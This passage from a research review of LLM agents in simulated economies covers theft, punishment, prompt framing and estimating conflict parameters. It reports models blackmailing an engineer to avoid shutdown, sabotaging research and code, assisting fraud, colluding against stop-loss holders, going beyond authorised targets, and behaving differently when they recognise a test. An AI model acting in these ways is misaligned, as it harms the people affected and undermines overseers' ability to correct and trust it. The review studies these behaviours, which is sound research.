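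Ng and Shen conclude that preventing theft works better than punishing it. They attribute the poor result for sanctions to free-riding, with each agent leaving others to pay for punishment, and the poor result for the court to fees that discouraged complaints. But these explain only why agents wouldn't use the tools, and agents that never use a tool should do about as well as agents without it. With sanctions available, agents earned 41% less than with talk alone, even before the first programmed cheat arrived. They may have used sanctions, each of which destroys at least 4 points and creates none, or the threat of anonymous punishment may have discouraged trade. Chance may also have had a large effect, since each version was run only once.

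The programmed cheats can't be deterred because they don't make decisions, so this part of the experiment tests only whether a mechanism limits the damage they do. Once the cheats had arrived, automatic punishment did somewhat better than talk alone, perhaps because it removed thieves by suspending repeat offenders from trading for three rounds. This result also suggests that punishment did badly mainly when agents had to pay for it themselves.

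The market stayed profitable without enforcement, even when 16 of its 34 members were cheats. Agents see each partner's record of past trades in their prompt, so they can avoid known thieves. This avoidance is an informal penalty that requires no fee or report.

### Punishment described at the moment of choice

Language models respond much more strongly when the prompt describes the punishment just before a single decision. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 profiles of people in each of four unnamed countries, with details such as age, income and drug use. They then had a model choose what each person would do when tempted to steal a luxury bag, hit a stranger with a bottle or sell sex. The prompt described the likely punishment at one of six levels, from no consequences to many years in prison. With Qwen2.5-72B and profiles from Country A, crime rose sharply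 at the lowest level and fell to zero at the fourth, where theft meant one to two years in prison.

This tests what the model predicts about people. The prompt tells it to simulate a person's decision and pick "the most likely behavior", so it can succeed by repeating the common belief that prison deters crime. It also relies on crude stereotypes. When the prompt didn't mention punishment, about 4.4% of the simulated drug users in Country A stole the bag, but none of the roughly 7,400 simulated people who didn't use drugs did. By contrast, agents in CoordX World faced the consequences over dozens of turns, and the main offender had a persona that encouraged conflict.

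Wang and colleagues also ran a longer simulation of a company and three workers, with more mixed results. When new laws banned one way of exploiting the workers, the company switched to another, much as agents in CoordX World switched from intimidation to punching. When courts reversed most decisions that favoured the workers, the workers filed about half as many lawsuits. Agents in CoordX World, by contrast, kept complaining to a dishonest host, although they had only two days to learn that complaining was useless.

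*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests q·s more directly. In the experiment, 12 models recommended a printer toner supplier to a company. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified supplier. One version of the prompt didn't mention a penalty. The others each described a different one, ranging from an unlikely audit with a $2,400 fine to a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. Each model answered every version 25 times.

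Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the most criminal Emergence World town, always obeyed the regulation when the prompt worded it as a command and mentioned no fine. When the prompt added the small, unlikely fine, it obeyed 34% of the time, and with the large, likely one it always obeyed. Grok 4.1 Fast, from the original Grok town, always obeyed the command, even with the small fine. When the prompt only stated that the regulation existed, Grok obeyed 60% of the time without a fine and 8% with the small one. Compliance rose to 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined.

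These models do respond to punishment, at least when they read about it just before a single choice. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to a study of Israeli daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres began fining them for it. In the one-turn rule, a fine should only make an offence less attractive, because it raises q·s. Here the small fine also seems to have lowered κ, by turning a prohibition into a cost. An experimenter who varies the fine and assumes that κ stays fixed would therefore misread the agents' response. The toner agents stood to save their employer money and took nothing from another agent, so their compliance rates may not apply to theft.

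Vaguer hints of oversight affect misbehaviour less. Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models and found that implying a human would review the agent's actions had weak and inconsistent effects.

Penalties can also work during training, when they change the model itself. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) penalised small models for answers that an automatic grader had overrated. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent mild penalties improved the models' answers more than rare severe ones, which were barely better than no penalty.

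## How prompts, roles and knowing it is a simulation change behaviour

In CoordX World, one agent with a persona that encouraged confrontation committed nine tenths of the crimes. The recorded thefts and attacks may therefore reflect how the agents were prompted more than any stable tendency to take. In controlled studies, which change one part of a prompt and keep the rest fixed, small changes in wording or layout can shift an agent's behavior by tens of percentage points, but a change that greatly affects one model can have almost no effect on another.

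### The wording of a request

In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a language-model agent trades in a simulated market and receives messages from a counterparty at the bank UBS. The counterparty makes six requests for the agent to collude at the expense of people with stop-loss orders, which trigger a trade once the price reaches a set level. The agent's trading instructions stay the same, and only the counterparty's framing varies.

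| Counterparty's framing | Requests the agent went along with | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 3 of 60 |
| Credit | 18% | 11 of 60 |
| Loss | 25% | 15 of 60 |
| Blame | 33% | 20 of 60 |

The counts come from ten episodes per framing, with six requests per episode. Stop-loss holders lost a total of $0.76 million under the neutral framing and $2.81 million under the blame framing. In the one-turn rule, this difference looks like a fall in reluctance, κ. But blame also gives the agent information, because a counterparty that blames it may treat it worse later, and the rule leaves out such consequences.

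Wording can matter even when it adds no such information. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested models in two games where selfish choices hurt the group, using prompts with an answer already filled in. Models kept this default more often when the wording read as an instruction than as permission, and this difference in wording mattered more than the choice of model.

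The language of the prompt can also affect how much agents cooperate. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models played the same public-goods game in English and Vietnamese, and cooperation often collapsed faster in Vietnamese. In both languages, though, the models cooperated more when the game multiplied contributions by a larger factor.

Some rewordings change little. *Corrupted by Reasoning* recast its public-goods game as a community project in which members make investments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94.0% of its tokens in the recast version, compared with 93.5% in the original. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed somewhat more than in the original but still tended to free-ride. The recast version ran only once.

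The format in which agents see the world also affects how much they produce. Before their two-agent trials, Masumori and Ikegami tried describing the survival grid as a list of coordinates and as a map drawn in text characters. According to *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, agents gathered two to three times as much energy with the list as with the map. An agent with less energy has more to gain from robbery, so a map that is hard to read could increase attacks even if the rules of the world stay the same.

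### The persona's layout and name

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed the layout of a persona without changing its meaning. Their agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperator is therefore a kind of taking, because the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 3 compared with mutual cooperation.

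Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the persona of a strategic agent that aims to maximise its payoff, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Against a scripted player that always cooperates, the agent with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than the agent with prose. Cooperating with that player earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the agent with the table defected in practically every round and the agent with prose in practically none. The agent with the list earned 1.46 points a round less than the one with the table, so it defected in about 27% of rounds.

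The same character would therefore get a κ below 2 points with one layout and at least 2 with another, unless the prose agent held back only to avoid retaliation.

When two agents whose prompts had the same layout played each other, those given lists cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given prose. Playing each other probably widened the gap, because each defection gives the other player a reason to defect.

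The effect of layout varied greatly by model, with a gap of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek would have suggested that layout hardly matters. Ye and colleagues found that moral language in the game's instructions raised cooperation, while changing how the prompt displayed past rounds usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. In the simulated town of Pokhara, even removing memory had no detectable effect.

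A persona's name can also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where an AI can sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. The researchers suggest that under another name the model detaches from the character that safety training gave it. If so, the names used in simulated towns, such as Flora and Kade, may also weaken the effect of that training.

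### Recognising a test

One sentence calling the survival grid a game seemed to restrain GPT-4o but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models can also recognise a test without being told. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. In all six models, given one prompt of each kind, the best probe would rank the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models hold the information, but not that it affects their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognise tests better, with the ability growing as a power of model size.

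According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that accompanies the model, Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did. The effects on its behavior have so far been modest.

Even if knowing it is in a test changes a model's behaviour only modestly, a perfect score is hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score of zero on a set of scenarios in which an AI can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. But Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on an expanded version of these scenarios, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025). The model had remarked so often that it was in a test that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in a similar real situation.

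Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. Its near-zero score is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Models' awareness of being tested also complicates newer results from OpenAI. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. A LessWrong commentary, also titled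 *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that the model's high awareness of tests makes it hard to be confident that it is better aligned. The drop from 48% to zero may well be a real improvement, but recognition of the test could account for part of it.

A model can recognise that it is being tested and still misjudge what the test measures. Forkast reports that in one test by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to adapt to the evaluation but was completely wrong about its purpose in about 70% of samples. So recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better behaved. In a simulated economy, it is unclear whether recognition would make behaviour better or worse. A model that takes the town for a safety test may avoid theft, while one that takes it for a strategy game may steal because it expects players to steal.

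### Stories in the training text

A model's expectations about a scene come partly from its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch, each with different text about AI in its training data. They then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful and would help an AI acquire resources, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals.

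| Training text about AI | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative because the models had read no added documents about those scenarios, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. The good examples still cut harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. After further training in helpful and harmless conversation, and with a prompt asking for those qualities, the gap between the first and last models remained large, at 34% to 9%. However, the model that had read the bad examples now chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text, so reading bad examples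 doesn't necessarily make a model behave worse. The models also only chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in a world.

Kutasov and colleagues worked with larger models that could act through tools. They think Claude took the blackmail test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. They trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The drop fits their explanation, but the documents also taught the model what its developer wanted, and that may have lowered the rate without changing how the model expected AIs in stories to behave.

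A starving agent next to a neighbour with food is also a familiar scene in fiction. Neither study tested a simulated economy, so it is unknown how much of the theft in these economies comes from such stories.

### Whether agents do what they say

Asking an agent whether it would steal takes much less computation than running a simulated town for 15 days. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. The two often differ in language models, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask.

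*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared agents' stated commitments with their behaviour under pressure. In every run, the agent claimed a strong or absolute commitment to complying. Agents running on GLM then broke that commitment in 6.2% of runs, those on DeepSeek in 5.5% and those on Gemma in 2.9%. Because every agent made the same claim, it couldn't be used to predict which ones would fail. More specific questions might help predict this, but the study didn't test any.

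A model's statements about its values may be more useful for comparing models than for predicting a single run. Among the experimental models that Kutasov and colleagues trained, those that gave better answers to open questions about Claude's values also did better on the blackmail test. But these models all had similar training, so the correlation may not hold for models from different developers. Even the same model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

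Some evidence on simulated taking, such as the thefts that DeepSeek-R1 planned in *Survival Games*, consists of statements alone.

### The validation critique and the replies

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that simulate social behavior with language models. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some used a language model as the judge. Most drew their conclusions from a single run. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a model may simply repeat published findings from its training data.

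Cost partly explains the lack of repeated runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls cost $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025, and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values each of two parameters, ten times per combination, takes 1,000 runs. That comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the second figure as half a million, which doesn't match their own prices.)

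Some of the experiments on taking and producing already answer parts of this critique. Regmi and colleagues kept a full ledger and compared matched pairs of runs, so their results don't depend on anyone's impression of the town. Zhang and Shang pre-registered their work, as did Hyland-Wood and colleagues, which limits the temptation to pick a favourable measure afterwards. Emergence World's public logs let outsiders check how its agents died.

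These practices help establish what happened in a run and whether chance could explain it, but not whether the result would hold under a different prompt. To test that, Ye and colleagues propose an audit in which researchers state a claim, list the design choices that shouldn't affect it, vary those choices and report what changed. Larooij and Törnberg consider such internal checks to be verification, which can't establish that a simulation matches the real world. Ye and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that a finding should be stable before anyone tries to compare it with reality.

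The critique applies most strongly to simulations meant to represent people, such as *Law in Silico*, which uses profiles of imaginary citizens. Language-model agents needn't resemble humans when the agents themselves are the subject of study, but it is still uncertain whether they behave the same way outside the simulated world.

### Role-play and deployed agents

One could conclude that the findings are uninformative because the agents are only playing parts. If a model writes a theft because the scene calls for one, the theft is evidence about the scene. The game sentence, the invented names and the story-like prompts support this view.

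The Next Web argues that an AI playing a harmful role produces the same output and does the same harm as one that intends it. Deployed agents, like simulated ones, work from a prompt, often with a role and a name that a company has chosen. Their sensitivity to prompts, roles and names is therefore a risk in itself, and experiments that measure it produce real findings.

How well this reply holds depends on whether the cue that changed the behaviour also occurs in deployment. Counterparties that assign blame, product names other than Claude and personas written as lists are all ordinary in business, so the effects of these cues could well carry over. Few companies will tell an agent that it can kill its neighbour for energy, so the effects of that cue are less likely to carry over. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in settings closer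 to office work, where frontier models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

The effect sizes in the table aren't directly comparable because the measures differ. The comparisons of whole towns are weaker evidence than the others because the towns differed in more than one way.

| Influence | What changed | Effect | Sample | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Prompt calls the world a game | Attacks: 83% to 17% (GPT-4o), 50% to 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Probably 6 trials each | *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* |
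| Framing | Counterparty uses blame | Collusion: 5% to 33% | 10 episodes each | *A Push Down the Mountain* |
| Framing | Prompt adds a small, unlikely fine | Compliance: 100% to 34% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 25 answers each | Okamoto and colleagues |
| Persona | List instead of prose | Cooperation gap: 76 points (GPT-5.2), 1 point (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 30 runs each | Ye and colleagues |
| Persona | One agent in ten seeks conflict | That agent commits 90% of crimes | 26 runs | Hyland-Wood and colleagues |
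| Model | Gemini 3 Flash instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Crimes: 0 to 683 | 1 published run each | Akkil and colleagues |
| Model | gpt-oss-20b instead of Qwen3.8-27B | Median wealth: down 22.9% | 9 matched pairs | Regmi and colleagues |
| Peers | Grok agents in a mixed town instead of an all-Grok town | Crimes as a share of actions: 4.6% to 0.4% | 1 published run each | Akkil and colleagues |
| Peers | One GPT-4o-mini replaces one of five GPT-4-turbo agents | Lake lasts 3.7 months instead of 12 | 3 runs each | Curvo and colleagues |

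## Estimating appropriation parameters from simulated behaviour

Even when the model and the prompt stay the same, a low theft rate may mean either that the agents are reluctant to steal or that theft is not very profitable. Economists call this an identification problem, because several sets of parameters fit the same data. Simulations have an advantage over real societies because the researcher sets the cost of theft and can change it, but few researchers have used this advantage.

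### Two towns with the same theft rate

Suppose that agents in two towns come across goods worth anywhere from 0 to 10 units, with every value equally likely. Theft always succeeds, nobody punishes it, and the agents have nothing else to do with the turn. By the one-turn rule, an agent steals when the goods are worth more than c + κ, the cost of an attempt plus the agent's reluctance. An attempt costs 8 units in Easton, where agents have no reluctance, and 2 units in Weston, where they have a reluctance of 6. Both populations therefore steal when the goods are worth more than 8 units, which is 20% of the time.

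| Theft rate | Easton (κ = 0) | Weston (κ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 20% |
| After the cost falls by 2 units in both towns | 40% | 40% |
| After the cost falls to zero in both towns | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the cost of theft doesn't always reveal the difference between the towns. If the cost falls by 2 units in both, theft rises equally, because the agents respond only to the sum of cost and reluctance. The towns diverge once theft costs the same in both. To find the reluctance, κ, a researcher must know the cost and subtract it from the value at which agents start to steal. This is hard in a real town but easy in a simulation, where the cost is in the program.

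The subtraction still counts an agent's other reasons for holding back, such as fear of retaliation or a mistaken belief that theft will fail, as reluctance. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Language models often made offers that looked altruistic, but their written reasoning showed that the offers reflected the risk of refusal.

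Agents that divide a budget between production and fighting raise the same problem. In the basic model, selfish parties who each have resources R put F = mR/(1 + m) into fighting, where m is the decisiveness of fighting, so m = F/(R − F). If agents put 20 of their 100 units into fighting, the model reproduces their behaviour with m = 0.25. This is an effective appropriation parameter, a value that makes the model match how much a population takes, whatever rule the program uses. If the program uses m = 1, selfish agents would have spent 50 units on fighting, so something is restraining these agents.

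One way to add restraint to the model is to subtract k from an agent's payoff for each unit it spends on fighting. The best choice for identical parties then becomes

F = mR / (1 + m + 2k)

and the effective decisiveness is m/(1 + 2k). For agents that spend 20 units at m = 1, k is 1.5. Doubling m would raise their spending to 33 units, but it would do the same for selfish agents who started at m = 0.25. As in the two towns, only knowing the true m tells the two populations apart.

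Knowing m isn't enough if the formula is wrong. The agents may put a fifth of any budget into arms out of habit, in which case doubling m would not change that share. To rule this out, the researcher has to vary m.

### Fitting a choice model

The one-turn rule treats each choice as certain, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Economists often describe such choices with a logit model, which gives the probability of each action. Here it would be

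P(take) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(G − κ)))

where G = p·θ·V·(1 − δ) − c − q·s − w is the gain from taking instead of producing. The parameter λ measures how strongly the agent responds to that gain. When λ is very large, the agent follows the one-turn rule almost exactly, and when λ is zero, it takes half the time whatever the gain. Reluctance also has a simple meaning in this model, as the gain at which an agent takes half the time.

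The data in the next table are invented. In the baseline row, the victim holds 30 units, half of them exposed, and the attacker puts twice as much into the fight as the victim. With m = 1, the attacker wins two thirds of the time, so the expected loot is 10. An attempt costs 2 and gathering would yield 4, so G = 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. Each other row changes one parameter.

| Change from the baseline (invented data) | Gain G | Robberies in 200 decisions | Model's prediction |
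|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 70 | 72 |
| Decisiveness raised from 1 to 2 | 6 | 102 | 101 |
| Exposed share raised from 0.5 to 0.7 | 8 | 130 | 130 |
| Cost raised from 2 to 6 | 0 | 30 | 29 |
| Expected fine raised from 0 to 4 | 0 | 60 | 29 |

Fitting the model to the first four rows gives λ ≈ 0.30 and κ ≈ 5.9, with a 95% interval for κ of about 5.4 to 6.5. Readers can see roughly the same thing in the table without fitting the model, since the agents rob about half the time when the gain is 6.

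The baseline row alone is not enough for this estimate, because a robbery rate of 35% at a gain of 4 fits a κ of 4.6 with a λ of 1 and a κ of 10.2 with a λ of 0.1 equally well. An agent that responds only weakly to incentives can therefore look like a very reluctant one.

The last row shows why the parameters should vary separately. An expected fine of 4 lowers the gain as much as an extra cost of 4, so the model predicts 29 robberies. The invented agents committed 60, as if the fine had cut κ to just under 3. Gemini 3 Flash did something similar when buying printer toner, breaking the rule more often when it faced a small, unlikely fine. A researcher who compared only the baseline and the fine would have estimated κ at about 15, two and a half times the value from the other rows.

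The 95% interval also assumes that the 200 decisions are independent, but decisions by ten agents in one run are not, because the agents share quarrels and memories. A realistic interval would have to be based on differences between runs, which were very large in CoordX World. Crime there also showed no steady response to the expected penalty. If λ is close to zero, the data barely constrain κ, since an agent that ignores gains has no particular gain at which it starts to take.

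### Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have run experiments of this kind with people since the 1990s. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 participants. In pairs that met once or repeatedly, each player divided an endowment between producing a joint income and fighting over it. When the rules favoured fighting more, people produced less, as the model predicts.

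The experiments also tested the paradox of power, the tendency of poorer parties to catch up by fighting harder. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness is high enough. Under some of the rules they tested, the gap in income was smaller than the gap in endowments.

Less fighting can be a sign of more effective weapons as well as weaker ones. *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter, 1997) tests a model in which predation goes from zero to full and then back to partial as attack becomes more effective against defence. When attack is very effective, an attacker can take most of what there is with only part of its resources. Play moved clearly towards these predictions over eight periods, mostly in the first few. A moderate level of attack in a simulated town could likewise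 mean that weapons are very effective, and a researcher would need data from several settings to know whether they are.

The best-documented comparison of predicted and observed behaviour comes from Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*. In each of 30 rounds, ten students chose to be producers or predators, and producers chose how much of their time to spend on defence. Producers kept a share

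D / (D + eP)

of their output, where P is the number of predators per producer, D is the ratio of defence time to production time, and e is the effectiveness of predation. This has the same form as the contest success function with m = 1, except that e multiplies the predators' side.

With e set at 3.4, the equilibrium has seven predators and three producers, and the producers spend 70% of their time on defence. In another version, an eleventh player acted as a government and set a level of defence that all producers had to follow. The government's best choice is 80%, just enough to make predation unprofitable.

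| Version | Predators predicted | Predators observed | Defence predicted | Defence observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government | 7 of 10 | Slightly more than 7 | 70% | 56% |
| Government sets defence | 0 of 10 | 0.6 on average | 80% | 79% |

The observed figures are averages over the last ten rounds of three sessions per version. The figure for defence without a government is low mainly because of one session, where defence averaged 29%. In the other two it averaged about 69%, almost exactly as predicted.

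The unusual session shows how to tell reluctance from mistaken beliefs. Duffy and Kim's payoff formula implies that nine of ten selfish players should have become predators, given how little the producers there defended themselves, but only about eight did on average. Mistaken beliefs are a likelier explanation for the gap than reluctance, because Duffy and Kim also asked players to forecast what the others would do, and most choices were the best response to the player's own forecast. Asking language-model agents for a forecast before each choice would allow the same check, if their stated forecasts match the ones they act on.

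We can also learn little from these results about how reluctant people are to steal when they recognise it as stealing, because the instructions called predators "Type A" players and defence "Action 1". With such neutral labels, a player may see only a choice between two columns of payoffs. Language models' behaviour can depend heavily on wording, so a researcher could have them play the same game with neutral labels and with the word "steal", and compare the two estimates of κ.

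The players in Duffy and Kim's experiment could not talk, so the government's binding announcement was the only message they received. In equilibrium, each player could earn $1.20 a round with the announcement, compared with $0.60 for predators and $0.41 for producers without it. The players acting as government sometimes lowered defence to 70%, hoping everyone would keep producing, but predation returned.

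People can also reach peace through their actions. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated play greatly reduced fighting because some groups stopped altogether, often after heavy early conflict. To stop, players had to send costly signals of peaceful intent. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) studied a laboratory state of nature similar to Powell and Wilson's Hobbesian jungles. Participants could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Letting them form groups did not lead to more cooperation and may have made conflict worse.

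*Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?* (Bruner and Oxoby, 2008) varied something close to the exposed share. In its one-shot, two-player game, stronger property rights reduced conflict and increased investment. The experiments with people therefore cover several of the technology parameters, and the participants mostly responded in the direction the theory predicts.

### Contests played by language models

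There is much less evidence for language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed comparisons of language models with people in strategic games and found none that used Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. In a Tullock contest, players spend money to win a prize, and the contest success function sets their chances. An all-pay auction, in which everyone pays but only the highest bidder wins, is the limit of this contest as m becomes infinite. No published experiment appears to vary decisiveness for language-model agents either, so it is unknown whether their fighting effort follows mR/(1 + m), though there is suggestive evidence from a few related games.

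In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) held a tournament with 207 strategies from people and 207 from language models. Each strategy divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. People won 4.63 states per duel on average, and the models won 4.37. The models relied more on stereotyped numbers, and 43% of their allocations to a state ended in 1, compared with 19% for people. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the models were drawn to 11, roughly 100 divided by nine.

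Their conclusion that people outperform language models depends on which models one counts. The published scores imply that the average human strategy earned about 238 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 averaged between 268 and 294, but weaker models lowered the overall model average. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The game also can't show how much a model would choose to spend on fighting, because the budget has no other use.

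Auctions offer a closer test of equilibrium play, although losing bidders usually pay nothing. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reasoning model bid almost exactly at equilibrium when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. Other models deviated, often in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions, most of these models bid too little, whereas people bid too much. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also reports systematic deviations by ChatGPT and DeepSeek in auctions where the item has the same unknown value for everyone.

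*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studies a game closer to conflict. Each round, agents choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. When the game had a fixed last round, every observed game ended in an attack. Standard theory predicts this, because agents have no future to protect in the last round, and expecting an attack then gives them a reason to attack earlier. Language models differed greatly in how often they attacked in the basic game, but changing the rules had the same main effects within each one. In the logit model, this suggests that κ differs between language models that respond to incentives in similar ways. The agents had nothing to produce, however, so the game does not show how they would divide a budget.

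Bhandary and colleagues let agents make that division. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry or arms over up to 40 turns, and both can deplete a shared biosphere. The side with more arms always wins and captures industry in proportion to its surplus of arms. When agents could see their neighbours' holdings, attacks almost tripled. Agents without this information had to guess whether an attack would succeed, so their low attack rate is poor evidence of reluctance.

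Announcing future attacks didn't make these agents more peaceful either. With announcements, the biosphere collapsed in 7% of runs instead of 40%, but attacks rose from 303 to 334 per run and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Agents could also announce one thing and do another, unlike Duffy and Kim's government, whose announcements bound everyone.

Bhandary and colleagues also ran the game with rule-based agents, which have numerical preferences for arming and attacking. One could estimate effective parameters by finding the preferences that best reproduce the language models' behaviour. The fitted preferences would describe the population in that world, but several combinations might fit equally well, as with Easton and Weston.

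Teo argues that language models retrieve the textbook solution to well-known games instead of working it out. If so, a model that spent exactly half its budget on fighting at m = 1 might only have recognised the game, and might behave quite differently in a town where nobody mentions contests. Teo's claim is too general. In one of the studies Teo lists, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the textbook solution is never to cooperate. Experimenters can still guard against recitation by avoiding the usual names and choosing an unusual value of m, such as 0.7, at which selfish agents with 100 units should each put 41 into fighting.

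### Parameters fixed and varied in the simulations

The next table sorts the main simulations by how they treat the technology parameters. "Undefined" means the world has no rule the parameter could apply to.

| Simulation | Decisiveness | Cost of taking | Exposed share | Punishment | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, two-agent trials | Undefined | Zero | All energy | None | Model, wording |
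| Moroni and colleagues, Sugarscape | Fixed, nearly infinite | Risk of death | All sugar | None | Grid size, amount of sugar |
| Dai and colleagues, Artificial Leviathan | Fixed S-curve | A day's work | Not reported | Retaliation only | Memory, population, randomness |
| Piatti and colleagues, GovSim | Fixed at 0 | Fewer fish later | The whole lake | None in the rules | Model, scenario, talk, hints |
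| Zhang and Shang | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Losing an election | Who assigns jobs, whether energy matters, wording |
| Akkil and colleagues, Emergence World | Undefined | A turn | Up to 10 credits | None | Model |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, CoordX World | Undefined | A turn | Fixed limit on loot | Varied | Proof, ease of reporting, refusal |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Fixed, infinite | Arms lost in the fight | Limited by surplus arms | Retaliation only | Information, announcements, reputation, size of the biosphere |

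No simulation in the table varies decisiveness or the cost of an attempt while holding everything else fixed. Comparing GovSim, where m is 0, with Sugarscape, where it is nearly infinite, wouldn't isolate the effect of m, because the two also differ in their models, prompts and kinds of taking.

CoordX World is the only entry in the table that deliberately varies punishment. Estimates from it would still be of limited use, because the expected penalty never exceeded the reward for intimidation and one agent committed most of the crimes. A logit model fitted to the whole town would mostly describe that agent's persona. Fitting each agent separately would be better, but most of the others committed too few crimes for a reliable estimate.

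Simple changes to the rules could also separate the two effects of a larger food supply. Adding a fixed wage for each turn of work would change w alone, as long as agents couldn't steal the wages. Changing how much of a victim's food a thief can reach would change θ alone.

The world built by Bhandary and colleagues would need only small changes to test decisiveness, because its agents already divide their capacity between industry and arms. Researchers would have to replace the rule that the larger force always wins with the ratio formula, tell the agents the odds, and run the game at several values of m. If the agents built more arms as m rose, they would be responding to the technology as the production-appropriation model predicts. If they built the same amount at every m, their effective decisiveness would also stay the same, reflecting a fixed habit of arming rather than a response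 to m.

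## What agents have taken and produced outside simulations

Thieves in the simulated towns gained food, energy or credits they could use themselves. Agents that trade real goods or act on real systems have rarely kept anything. In the best-documented cases so far, they bargained for people who kept the goods, or took from outsiders to finish a task they had been assigned.

### Trading people's belongings

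In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let agents buy and sell their belongings (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. An agent with $100 to spend then haggled for them for a week without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

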